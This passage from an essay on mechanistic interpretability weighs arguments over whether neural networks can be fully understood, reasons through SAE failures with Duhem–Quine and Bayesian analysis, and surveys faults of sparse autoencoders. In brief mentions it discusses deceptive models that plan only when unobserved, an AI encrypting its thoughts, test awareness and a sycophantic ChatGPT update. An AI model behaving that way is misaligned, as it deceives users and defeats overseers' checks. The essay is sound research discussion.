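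They also argue that an advanced model is too large for a person to understand in full. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte (a billionth of a terabyte). If so short a description captured what the model does, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model to begin with. A summary could cover the model's main features, but it would leave out the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the dangerous ones.

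A paragraph is an unreasonably strict limit. Programmers understand operating systems well enough to repair them without keeping a whole system in mind, because they can look up the part they need. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* raised the more serious difficulty, which is that someone who looks up one part of a model must also know that nothing elsewhere in it overturns the answer. Programmers can often rely on the boundaries between modules for this, but there is no particular reason for training to produce such boundaries in a network.

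The commenter had once been more hopeful that good approximate arguments would be enough. This had come to seem harder in practice because networks tend to compensate for a disabled part, and because some attention heads, called "negative heads", push against the answer the model gives.

Other commenters on Gao's essay addressed the same problem. One proposed understanding one-layer models fully before moving on to two layers and then four. A mathematician asked whether there might be a valid explanation for every small region of the data but none for the model as a whole. If so, researchers could succeed on every example they tried and still not have what Gao wants. A third commenter warned that, in the worst case, an AI could encrypt its thoughts.

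*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* responds to this last kind of worry. It grants that it is probably impossible in principle to tell deception hidden in a model's weights from harmless randomness, but argues that the algorithms networks actually learn are a special class, much less like encryption than the worst case. An older essay, *The limited upside of interpretability*, suggests that an AI's interactions with its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can predict them more efficiently than letting them happen. If so, even a perfect account of the model would be a poor guide to what it will do in the world.

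None of this proves that full understanding is impossible, but nobody has proved that it is possible either. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, but they call this a hypothesis.

### Segerie's critique of 2023

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a different argument against the agenda in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), shortly before *Towards Monosemanticity* came out. Nanda had listed 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer, and Segerie disagreed with most of them.

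One of Segerie's main targets was "enumerative safety", Nanda's term for the hope of finding dangers by going through all of a model's features. Elhage and colleagues had already accepted that even a safe model would have a feature for deception, but Segerie thought this problem would defeat the whole plan. A model's awareness of its situation might consist of features for the date, its location and what its users need, and removing those would make it less useful. Segerie also quoted the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when somebody inspects it, because it might start planning only when it saw an opportunity.

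SAE results have little bearing on these objections. They would apply to a perfect dictionary, so a poor one doesn't make them any stronger.

Segerie also made a testable practical claim, that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. DeepMind's comparison on harmful requests does not clearly support this, because the linear probe that won also reads the model's activations. In Anthropic's auditing game, the only team that failed could only prompt the model, although the training data had helped the other teams. Segerie later became more optimistic about interpretability, largely because SAEs had worked better than he expected, but he still doubted that they could show a model to be safe.

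In a comment on Segerie's post, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Two years later, a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a similar point, asking how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the effects of their theories before inventing them. They couldn't have, but the same defence could be made for any curiosity-driven research, including research that never leads to a breakthrough.

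### Impossible, too late or unnecessary

Sceptics of full understanding may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

| Claim about full understanding | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| It is impossible | Explanations of small models keep growing and never become complete | A complete, tested explanation of a small model, then of a larger one |
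| It is possible but will come too late | AI becomes more capable much faster than researchers learn to explain it | AI systems speed up interpretability research |
| It is not needed | Partial methods catch the failures that matter | A dangerous failure that only a full account would have revealed |

The SAE results are weak evidence for the first claim, since a poor tool would produce them even if full understanding were possible. They are better evidence for the second, because the field spent years on SAEs and got less than it had hoped for. The relevant evidence for the third claim is that probes and steering vectors perform well, which would matter just as much without the SAE results.

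Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect the first claim is true and assert the third. Nanda's 2025 statements fit the second and third. In his July interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic way to understand one well enough to guarantee that it isn't deceptive.

Nanda explained why full understanding is difficult with the example of asking a model which sport Michael Jordan plays. The model looks up the fact, but it may also lean towards basketball because of the word "Jordan" or because basketball is a common sport, and it has to keep track of which language to answer in. To claim full understanding, a researcher would have to account for all of these small influences. He compared this to knowing someone well enough to say that they are speaking 1% faster because they slept half an hour less than usual.

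Wiblin makes the claim about time most clearly in the summary published with the interview, where he writes that the barriers are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy AI systems at or above human level. He also calls the most ambitious vision "probably dead", which is blunter than Nanda's own words in the interview. In December, Nanda's team made the third claim directly in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They accepted that they were giving up on complete reverse-engineering, and said that their real goal, making sure artificial general intelligence goes well, did not require it.

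Nanda and Hendrycks therefore agree that it is unwise to count on full understanding, but they disagree about how much to invest in the field. Hendrycks and Hiscott want to put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail, though they would not end all work on it. Nanda said he did not want people to "massively scale down our investment". He had once thought the field had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, but had come to think it had a high chance of being a "medium big deal". Their disagreement is a little smaller than this suggests, because Wiblin's summary also lists reasons why the field is probably too popular compared with other alignment research.

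They also disagree about what a lack of guarantees means. Nanda doesn't think any other kind of safety research can guarantee that a model is honest, any more than anyone can guarantee that a particular person will never betray them. He wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect safeguards, and by that standard a tool that finds deception some of the time is well worth having.

The two sides also disagree about rare cases. Nanda's team thinks that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main causes of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that researchers have hardly begun to explain. The team is willing to leave the tail unexplained. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that risks often arise in these rare cases. If they are right, even a good account of the legible structure could miss the behaviour that matters most.

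### Working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to start with a model's high-level characteristics. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. Steering vectors are a simple example. In support, they point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

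So even these critics want to examine and change what happens inside models to make them safer. They reject the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering them and the assumption that understanding has to start from neurons and circuits. If the agenda is to understand models from the inside well enough to check their safety, much of it survives their argument.

The comparisons in which probes and differences between averages beat SAEs are good evidence for the top-down approach. But the argument from compression applies to that approach too. A single direction for honesty is a far shorter summary of a model than a circuit diagram, so it should miss at least as many rare cases. Like a probe, it also usually finds only what somebody has thought to look for.

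Hendrycks has a stake in the alternative too. The essay lists what "we" have done with representation engineering, including making models more honest and having them unlearn knowledge with dangerous uses. Nanda is sceptical about unlearning in general. He thinks the field should call it "knowledge suppression", because models often still hold the knowledge they seem to have lost, and undoing the suppression is easier than teaching the knowledge again.

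The two approaches may also be less distinct than the essay implies. One commenter on the newsletter described a study of a small Llama model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. For 13 of 15 features, removing the feature on its own had almost no effect. But when the researchers grouped features that tended to be active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is an informal report about one small model, but the researchers used SAEs to find something close to the patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying.

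### A shared obstacle or a young field

If the failures of the five faded techniques count against the aim, they should share a cause in the nature of neural networks. Saliency maps don't fit this explanation, because they failed for a different reason. A simple check showed that they barely depended on what the model had learned. They were also never an attempt to find neurons or circuits.

In all of the other four, an explanation or a tool worked in some cases but failed when the neuron was given other images, when the researchers changed the texts or the format of the task, or when users tried new jailbreaks. We should expect this if the compression argument is right, because a short explanation should cover the typical cases and miss the rest.

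But the same thing would happen if researchers had simply been too quick to believe their first explanation. Nanda says this is easy to do, and cites a well-known study in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, as if the researchers had replaced the stored fact. Later work showed that the edit had overpowered the stored fact without replacing it. If a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered "Rome". Researchers can catch mistakes like this with better tests, so the mistakes are weak evidence about whether networks are understandable.

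One way to tell the two explanations apart is to see what happens as tests become stricter, and so far the evidence is mixed. Gao's team found much smaller circuits under a slightly stricter test than the one researchers used in 2022, but Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures proposed. The new work on neurons suggests that researchers gave up on one old approach too early, but it also matters that larger models need more neurons for each token, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect.

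The list is also selective, since it contains only disappointments. Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford University, describes some successes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), which he wrote for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. He points out that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of analysing an image model to build one of the best image classifiers of the time. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, led to better designs for another kind of language model.

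These are real results, but Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability. The field could hardly fail under so broad a definition, and its successes provide little evidence about whether researchers can reverse-engineer a model. Potts also notes that people once dismissed number theory and neural networks as useless, but a fair comparison would include dismissed fields that never recovered.

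Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that it is too early to judge. It estimates that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on interpretability full time, and says they have done so for only a few years. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe more than a decade of effort and millions of dollars in spending. Both descriptions can be true, but a decade of disappointing results is weaker evidence if very few people were working on interpretability for most of it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the conclusion that it is too early to judge.

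Goodfire and Potts both reply to the argument from complexity by comparing AI with biology. Biologists have made great progress with complex systems that they can only partly observe, whereas AI researchers can record every activation and repeat any experiment. This is a strong reply to the concern that the data is out of reach, but Hendrycks and Hiscott worry that even complete data may not have a short explanation. Goodfire answers that worry better by pointing out that researchers keep finding simple structure in models, such as a species' place on the tree of life in the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Goodfire admits that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour such structure will explain.

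Potts concedes the most on safety, where he says he still has no success story. When an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering in 2025, OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without any known help from interpretability. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

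He was writing in August 2025, before Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on Claude's replies in the wrong language. Both are the kind of success he lacked. In both cases, Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model without having to break it down into neurons and circuits.

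## How much one failure should lower confidence at each level

Hendrycks and Hiscott blame a run of failures on the aim of reverse-engineering networks, while Goodfire thinks the field is too young to judge. Philosophers of science have long argued about such disagreements, because a failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not what.

### Why a failed test leaves a choice

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that an experiment in physics can never refute a hypothesis in isolation. One of his examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the two speeds and found that light is slower in water. Arago, who had proposed the experiment, took such a result as proof that light does not consist of projectiles. But the prediction also depended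 on assumptions about the forces that water exerts on the projectiles, and those assumptions could have been wrong instead. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had seen any value in doing so.

In any field, if a hypothesis and several auxiliary assumptions together imply a result, and the result does not occur, at least one of them is false, but the experiment does not show which.

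Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. AI researchers are somewhere in between. They can change an SAE's training data and leave everything else alone, but they can't test it without also relying on a model, a set of examples and a measure of success.

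In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the philosopher Quine (1951) extended the argument beyond physics. He thought our beliefs face experience "only as a corporate body", so we can keep any one of them by changing enough of the others. In an extreme case, we could dismiss an observation as a hallucination or revise the laws of logic. Equally, no belief is safe from revision. Philosophers call the resulting difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem.

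Quine added that people naturally disturb their beliefs as little as possible. Someone who sees something unexpected on Elm Street will revise a belief about the houses there before revising physics. For the same reason, a researcher whose SAE fails will usually suspect the training data before the linear representation hypothesis. This habit is sensible, but it reflects how much work each revision would require, so it is not evidence that the training data was at fault.

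Duhem relied on what he called good sense to decide when to give up a theory. His example was Biot, who defended the projectile theory of light for years with one correction after another, and gave it up after Foucault's experiment although logic did not force him to. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that two physicists can disagree for a long time without either being illogical. He also warned that vanity makes people too lenient with their own system and too severe with other people's.

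### Four explanations of the probing result

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind predicted that a probe using a few SAE latents would detect harmful requests better than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar data. The prediction assumed that the SAE had found the model's concepts, that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few of them, and that a sparse probe would pick out those concepts and ignore accidental patterns. When the prediction failed, they offered four explanations.

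| Explanation | Where the fault would lie |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | The method, or the labels used in the test |
| The SAE did not learn the relevant concepts cleanly | The implementation |
| The dictionary lacks some of the relevant directions | The implementation |
| The dictionary represents accidental patterns as well as it represents the real signal | The way the probe uses the SAE |

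If harmful intent is not a simple combination of features, even a perfect SAE would have failed. Smith and colleagues think this may point to a fundamental problem, because developers want to detect concepts like harmful intent. But the concept may instead be fuzzy and depend on the labellers' values. They point out that the linear probe's strong performance on new data would then be surprising.

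If accidental patterns were the problem, researchers could remove the latents that represent them. The team had already done something similar when it used the SAE to find and correct flaws in its data, which helped both kinds of probe.

The team also ran experiments that tested some of these explanations separately. Fine-tuning on chat data brought a partial improvement, which suggests that part of the problem was the implementation. The researchers also reset some latents at random before fine-tuning, since the existing ones might have been unable to adapt to new concepts, and tried adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data. Neither change made a significant difference. Most of the information loss remained after fine-tuning, with the performance lost by using reconstructed activations on unfamiliar data falling only from 0.048 to 0.039.

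These results make it less likely that a little more of the right training data would have solved the problem. But the team warned that its setup might have been too noisy to detect small improvements.

None of the four explanations counts directly against the agenda or requires its core assumption to be false. The linear probe's near-perfect score is some evidence for the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, since a single direction was enough to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

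### Repairs that predict something new

If researchers can always blame an auxiliary assumption, they need some way to tell a reasonable repair from an excuse. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) rejected the rule that scientists should drop a theory as soon as a result contradicts it. His example was Prout's hypothesis that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Careful measurements put chlorine at 35.5. This contradicted Prout only if the chlorine was pure, which chemists believed because they trusted their purification procedures. Scientists later found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which those procedures could not separate.

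Lakatos evaluated whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme has a hard core of claims that its members agree not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail. The hard core corresponds to the core assumption. For SAEs, the protective belt includes the dictionary size, the training data, the sparsity penalty, the choice of layer and how researchers describe latents.

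A programme is progressive if its successive theories predict new facts and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if they predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it came back 72 years later, as he had calculated. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism, whose defenders, he thought, explained each failed prediction only after the event.

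By this test, the record of dictionary learning is mixed. Newer SAE designs lowered reconstruction error, as intended, but hardly improved probing. But with attribution graphs, Anthropic's researchers unexpectedly discovered that a model can plan its rhymes. Lakatos would probably have counted that as a new fact, although it supports the hard core less if somebody could have found the same plan by studying neurons.

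The test also can't determine when researchers should give up on a programme. Astronomers kept Newton's theory for decades even though it did not fit the orbit of Mercury. Lakatos thought they were right to keep it, although the theory turned out to be wrong. He also accepted that a degenerating programme can recover. Mayo (1996) points out in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* that Lakatos conceded that scientists can defend any hard core "progressively" by blaming suitable auxiliary hypotheses.

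Lakatos also thought scientists should not eliminate a theory until they have accepted a better one. A laboratory following this rule can still stop working on a method without rejecting the theory behind it.

### Dividing the blame with probabilities

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Jon Dorling applied it to Duhem's problem in 1979 and extended the analysis in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). His main example is the moon, whose motion seemed to be speeding up. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained the effect, but Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected prediction did not match the observations. Astronomers lost hardly any confidence in Newton's theory and instead gave up the auxiliary assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too weak to matter.

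Dorling showed that this reaction could be rational. He gave Newton's theory $T$ a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption $H$ a probability of 0.6. He also estimated that only 2% of the rival theories, weighted by how plausible scientists found them, would produce such an effect if $H$ were true. The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If $o$ stands for odds and $r$ for the 2%, then

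$$o_{\text{new}}(T) = \frac{o(T)}{1 + r\,o(H)} = \frac{9}{1 + 0.02 \times 1.5} \approx 8.74.$$

The probability of the theory therefore falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

The theory survived because almost none of its rivals could explain the moon's motion any better, not because it was more probable than the auxiliary assumption to begin with. Even if the theory starts at a probability of 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and about 0.07. Dorling thought Marx's theory was in a much worse position when workers' living standards rose, because its rivals could easily explain the rise.

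Michael Strevens's 2001 paper on the Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses isolates a simpler case, in which all that scientists learn from the failure is that the theory and the auxiliary assumption are not both true. Then

$$P_{\text{new}}(T) = P(T)\,\frac{1 - P(H \mid T)}{1 - P(H \mid T)\,P(T)},$$

where $P(H \mid T)$ is the probability of the auxiliary assumption if the theory is true. With Dorling's starting values of 0.9 and 0.6, the theory falls to 0.78. If scientists are 90% sure of the auxiliary assumption, the theory falls to 0.47. The more they trusted everything else in the test, the more of the blame falls on the theory.

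In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo (1997) objects that such calculations don't solve Duhem's problem. She compares Dorling's exercise to a homework assignment to find beliefs that would justify whatever verdict scientists have reached. If we swap the numbers assigned to the theory and the auxiliary assumption, the same procedure puts the blame on the theory. In her view, scientists who want to blame an auxiliary assumption have to test it separately rather than rely on their confidence in the main theory. Hartmann (2024) also doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos, but defends Bayesian methods as a way to analyse scientific reasoning.

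Mayo is right that the calculation can't determine what anyone should believe at the start. It can still show why two groups draw different conclusions from the same result, and which of their disagreements affect those conclusions most.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from any research group. Suppose that a method fails a test with probability 0.2 if the core assumption is true and the tool is good, 0.9 if the assumption is true but the tool is poor, and 0.95 if the assumption is false. The two groups agree on all of this, but start with different beliefs:

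- Group one gives the assumption a probability of 0.8 and thinks that, if it is true, the tool has a 0.3 chance of being good.
- Group two gives the assumption a probability of 0.5 and thinks that, if it is true, the tool has a 0.7 chance of being good.

The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imagined cases that match each group's beliefs. Group one expects the assumption to be true in 800 of them. The tool is good in 240 of those 800, and it fails in a fifth of the 240, which is 48 cases.

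| | Group one: cases | Group one: failures | Group two: cases | Group two: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption true, tool good | 240 | 48 | 350 | 70 |
| Assumption true, tool poor | 560 | 504 | 150 | 135 |
| Assumption false | 200 | 190 | 500 | 475 |
| Total | 1,000 | 742 | 1,000 | 680 |

Once the method has failed, only the cases in which it fails are relevant. For group one, the assumption is true in 552 of 742 failures, so its probability falls from 0.8 to about 0.74. For group two, it is true in 205 of 680, so its probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.30.

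Group two loses more confidence in the assumption because it thought the tool was mature. Group one expected a poor tool, which would probably have failed even if the assumption were true. How strongly each group believed the assumption beforehand matters less. A group that started at 0.8 for the assumption but shared group two's opinion of the tool would fall to about 0.63.

To include the agenda, suppose both groups give it a 0.6 chance of success if the assumption is true and a 0.4 chance if it is false, since another method might not need the assumption. Suppose also that the failure affects the agenda only through the assumption.

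| Probability that | Group one: before | Group one: after | Group two: before | Group two: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumption is true and the tool is good | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| The core assumption is true | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The agenda will succeed | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Both groups lose most of their confidence in the tool and very little in the agenda. Someone who thought the agenda could not succeed without the assumption would lower their confidence in both by the same proportion.

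The groups also make similar predictions. Group one thinks the same tool has a 13% chance of passing another test of the same difficulty, and group two thinks 14%. For a new tool that is as likely to be good as they originally thought the old one was, the figures are 24% and 21%. They could therefore agree that a new tool is more likely to pass while disagreeing sharply about whether the assumption is true.

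### One tool failing four times, or four tools failing once

Now suppose that group one sees four failures instead of one. If they all come from the same tool, it is either good in all four tests or poor in all four. The probability of four failures if the assumption is true is then

$$0.3 \times 0.2^4 + 0.7 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.460.$$

If the assumption is false, the probability is $0.95^4$, or about 0.815. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of the assumption is

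$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.460}{0.8 \times 0.460 + 0.2 \times 0.815} \approx 0.69.$$

If each failure comes from a new tool with its own 0.3 chance of being good, the probability of each failure when the assumption is true is $0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.69$. Four failures then have a probability of $0.69^4$, or about 0.227, and confidence in the assumption falls to about 0.53.

| Number of failures | Probability of the assumption, same tool | Probability of the assumption, new tool each time |
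|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

After one failure, group one thinks the tool is about 91% likely to be poor even if the assumption is true. A poor tool fails nearly as often as any tool would if the assumption were false, so further failures of that tool add little evidence against the assumption. A new tool's failure counts for more because that tool might have been good.

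The negative results on SAEs fall between these two cases. Most of them came from SAEs in the Gemma Scope collection, so they are more like repeated failures of one tool. The SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues tested on a Llama model came from another group, but they belonged to the same family and may have shared its faults, so they were only partly a new tool.

The older techniques that Hendrycks and Hiscott list are more like new tools, but their failures add up in this way only if the techniques depend on the same assumption. Saliency maps do not depend on the assumption that a model's activations are sums of recoverable features, so their failure is almost no evidence about whether that assumption is true. Different tools can also all fail because the tests are flawed. If every test favours methods that start from a known concept, four tools built for discovery could all fail for that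 reason.

### Where the real groups probably disagree

None of the research groups has put its position in these terms, but their arguments suggest that they would disagree about, among other things, the chance that the tool was good. Smith and colleagues' argument from the shortage of clear successes holds only if the tool has had enough time and work to show what it can do. Anthropic's researchers already considered dictionary learning imperfect, so a disappointing result surprised them less. Gao, who thinks that better tools can make networks understandable, resembles group one even more closely.

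They also start with different degrees of belief in the assumption. DeepMind's team doubted part of it, and the argument from compression would make Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt most methods of full reverse-engineering before seeing any results.

The chance that a good tool would fail the test matters just as much. That chance was 0.2 in the example. After their experiment, Smith and colleagues were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. If the chance is 0.6 instead, one failure lowers confidence in the assumption only from 0.8 to 0.77 for group one, and from 0.5 to 0.42 for group two. People who want SAEs mainly for discovery would probably set the chance high.

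The change in confidence also depends on what people count as the result. In the experiment where the SAE failed, the linear probe succeeded. Suppose group one thinks this success was twice as likely if the core assumption is true as if it is false, whether or not the SAE fails. The two results together would then raise its confidence in the assumption from 0.80 to about 0.85. This increase is reasonable if the assumption is only that models represent some concepts as directions, but much less reasonable if it is that a dictionary can recover all of them, since one successful probe is weak evidence for that.

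A group can decide to stop working on SAEs without assigning a low probability to any of these versions of the assumption. After one failure, group one still thinks the assumption is probably true but gives the tool only a 6% chance of being good, so it would have reason to move its researchers to something else, as DeepMind did.

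## Are the faults of sparse autoencoders fixable, or is the assumption behind them false?

Researchers can study SAEs separately from the assumption behind them. They have found several specific faults in SAEs, worked out how some of them arise, and largely repaired at least one. Experiments with artificial data are especially useful because the researchers choose the features themselves. If an SAE fails on data that fits the core assumption, the assumption can't be the cause.

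### Absorption and the Matryoshka repair

A latent that seems to track a concept can fail to activate on some examples of it for no obvious reason. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced this to features that imply other features, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose a model stores "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and its activation on the word "short" is their sum. An SAE with one latent for each feature needs both at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. A single latent that points along the sum can rebuild the activation alone, for a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that includes the S direction, and a "starts with S" latent that stays off for that word. Chanin and colleagues call this effect "feature absorption".

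"A is for Absorption" reproduced feature absorption with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the latent for the general feature switched off whenever the specific one was present. The features were linear and sparse, as the core assumption requires, so the training objective caused the fault.

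The same thing happens in real models. In Gemma 2 2B, one Gemma Scope latent activates on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", which activates a second latent instead. The second latent's direction is about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for initial S as the first's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it supplies roughly the same amount of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it, and larger and sparser SAEs had more of it. A latent for deception with the same fault could look reliable on every example a researcher checked and still miss cases nobody could predict.

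Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the objective. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents as five nested dictionaries, named after Russian dolls. The first 2,048 latents have to rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. Leaving out a minor term, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2,$$

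where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. The smallest dictionary has little room for latents about single words. If its "starts with S" latent stayed off for "short", its reconstruction would lack the S direction, so the general latent has to cover all the cases.

With 40 latents active on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that faults such as absorption come from short-sighted training objectives and that other problems with SAEs may have equally simple solutions.

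The evidence on absorption favours the view that the tool was immature. However, the measurement covers only first letters, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer designs, including a Matryoshka SAE, were hardly better for probing. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will find the same useful features.

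### Whether there is one right list

Many researchers hoped SAEs would find a canonical set of units, meaning a unique, complete list of features that can't be broken down further. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

To test for completeness, Bussmann and colleagues moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they carried information it had lacked. Others could only replace latents it already had. When the researchers doubled the number of latents, they found that about a third of the larger SAE's latents were new in this sense, and the rest expressed familiar concepts more sparsely.

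Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first one's directions to test whether latents can be broken down, and found that many were combinations. Chanin and colleagues cite an example from related work in which a latent for Einstein split into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

We would expect the first result from any dictionary that is too small, even if a canonical list exists. The second may have the same cause as absorption. If a model has separate features for three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe all nine combinations. But using one latent for "red triangle" incurs a lower sparsity penalty than using two for "red" and "triangle", so a large SAE may learn a latent for each combination instead. The latents of Matryoshka SAEs overlap less, which suggests that the standard training objective causes some of these combined latents.

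These results show that the SAEs people have trained did not find a canonical list of units, but models could still have one. Leask and colleagues suggested that researchers either look for canonical units by other means or accept that the right dictionary size depends on the task.

### Different seeds, different features

SAE training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If there were one list of features and SAEs reliably found it, the seed would make no difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched each latent in one SAE to its best counterpart in another and counted the two as shared if their weights pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

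Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine of the smaller SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unshared latents were easy to describe, so any single SAE misses concepts that another would find. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

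Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the differences more closely by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones, which almost never reappeared, mostly responded to superficial things such as word fragments. Because unstable latents were active less often, the researchers switched off four times as many of them as stable ones, but this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

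The unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they covered nearly the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues produced a similar effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had independent directions and 20 others lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Twenty directions in a plane overlap so much that many other sets of directions describe the data about equally well. The SAEs recovered the plane but not the individual directions used to generate the data.

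Stability also depends on the SAE's design. In this table, a stable latent reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and an unstable one reappears in at most 5%. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
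| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older ReLU design is the most stable but reconstructs activations less well. More training helps the TopK design only up to a point, since about 8% of its latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Pooling latents from several runs and starting a new SAE from the ones that reappeared most often worked better. After brief further training, the new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations almost as well. However, this method requires training several SAEs first.

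A single run may be enough to find out which latents to trust. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used six statistics from one run to predict which latents were stable, with an AUROC of 0.869. It also found that about 64% of latents were stable when 64 were active at once, but almost none were when 256 were active.

Seed dependence therefore comes partly from the autoencoder's design, which researchers can improve. But when many sets of directions fit the data equally well, a better optimiser can't determine which set the model uses.

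### Features that are not single directions

One direction can't capture the shape of some concepts. The days of the week repeat, and language models represent them roughly as a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curves and curved surfaces, or manifolds, in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as age, temperature and colour. When they gradually moved an activation from one day's point to another's, such as from Wednesday's to Thursday's, the model's output also changed smoothly. This suggests the shape affects what the model does.

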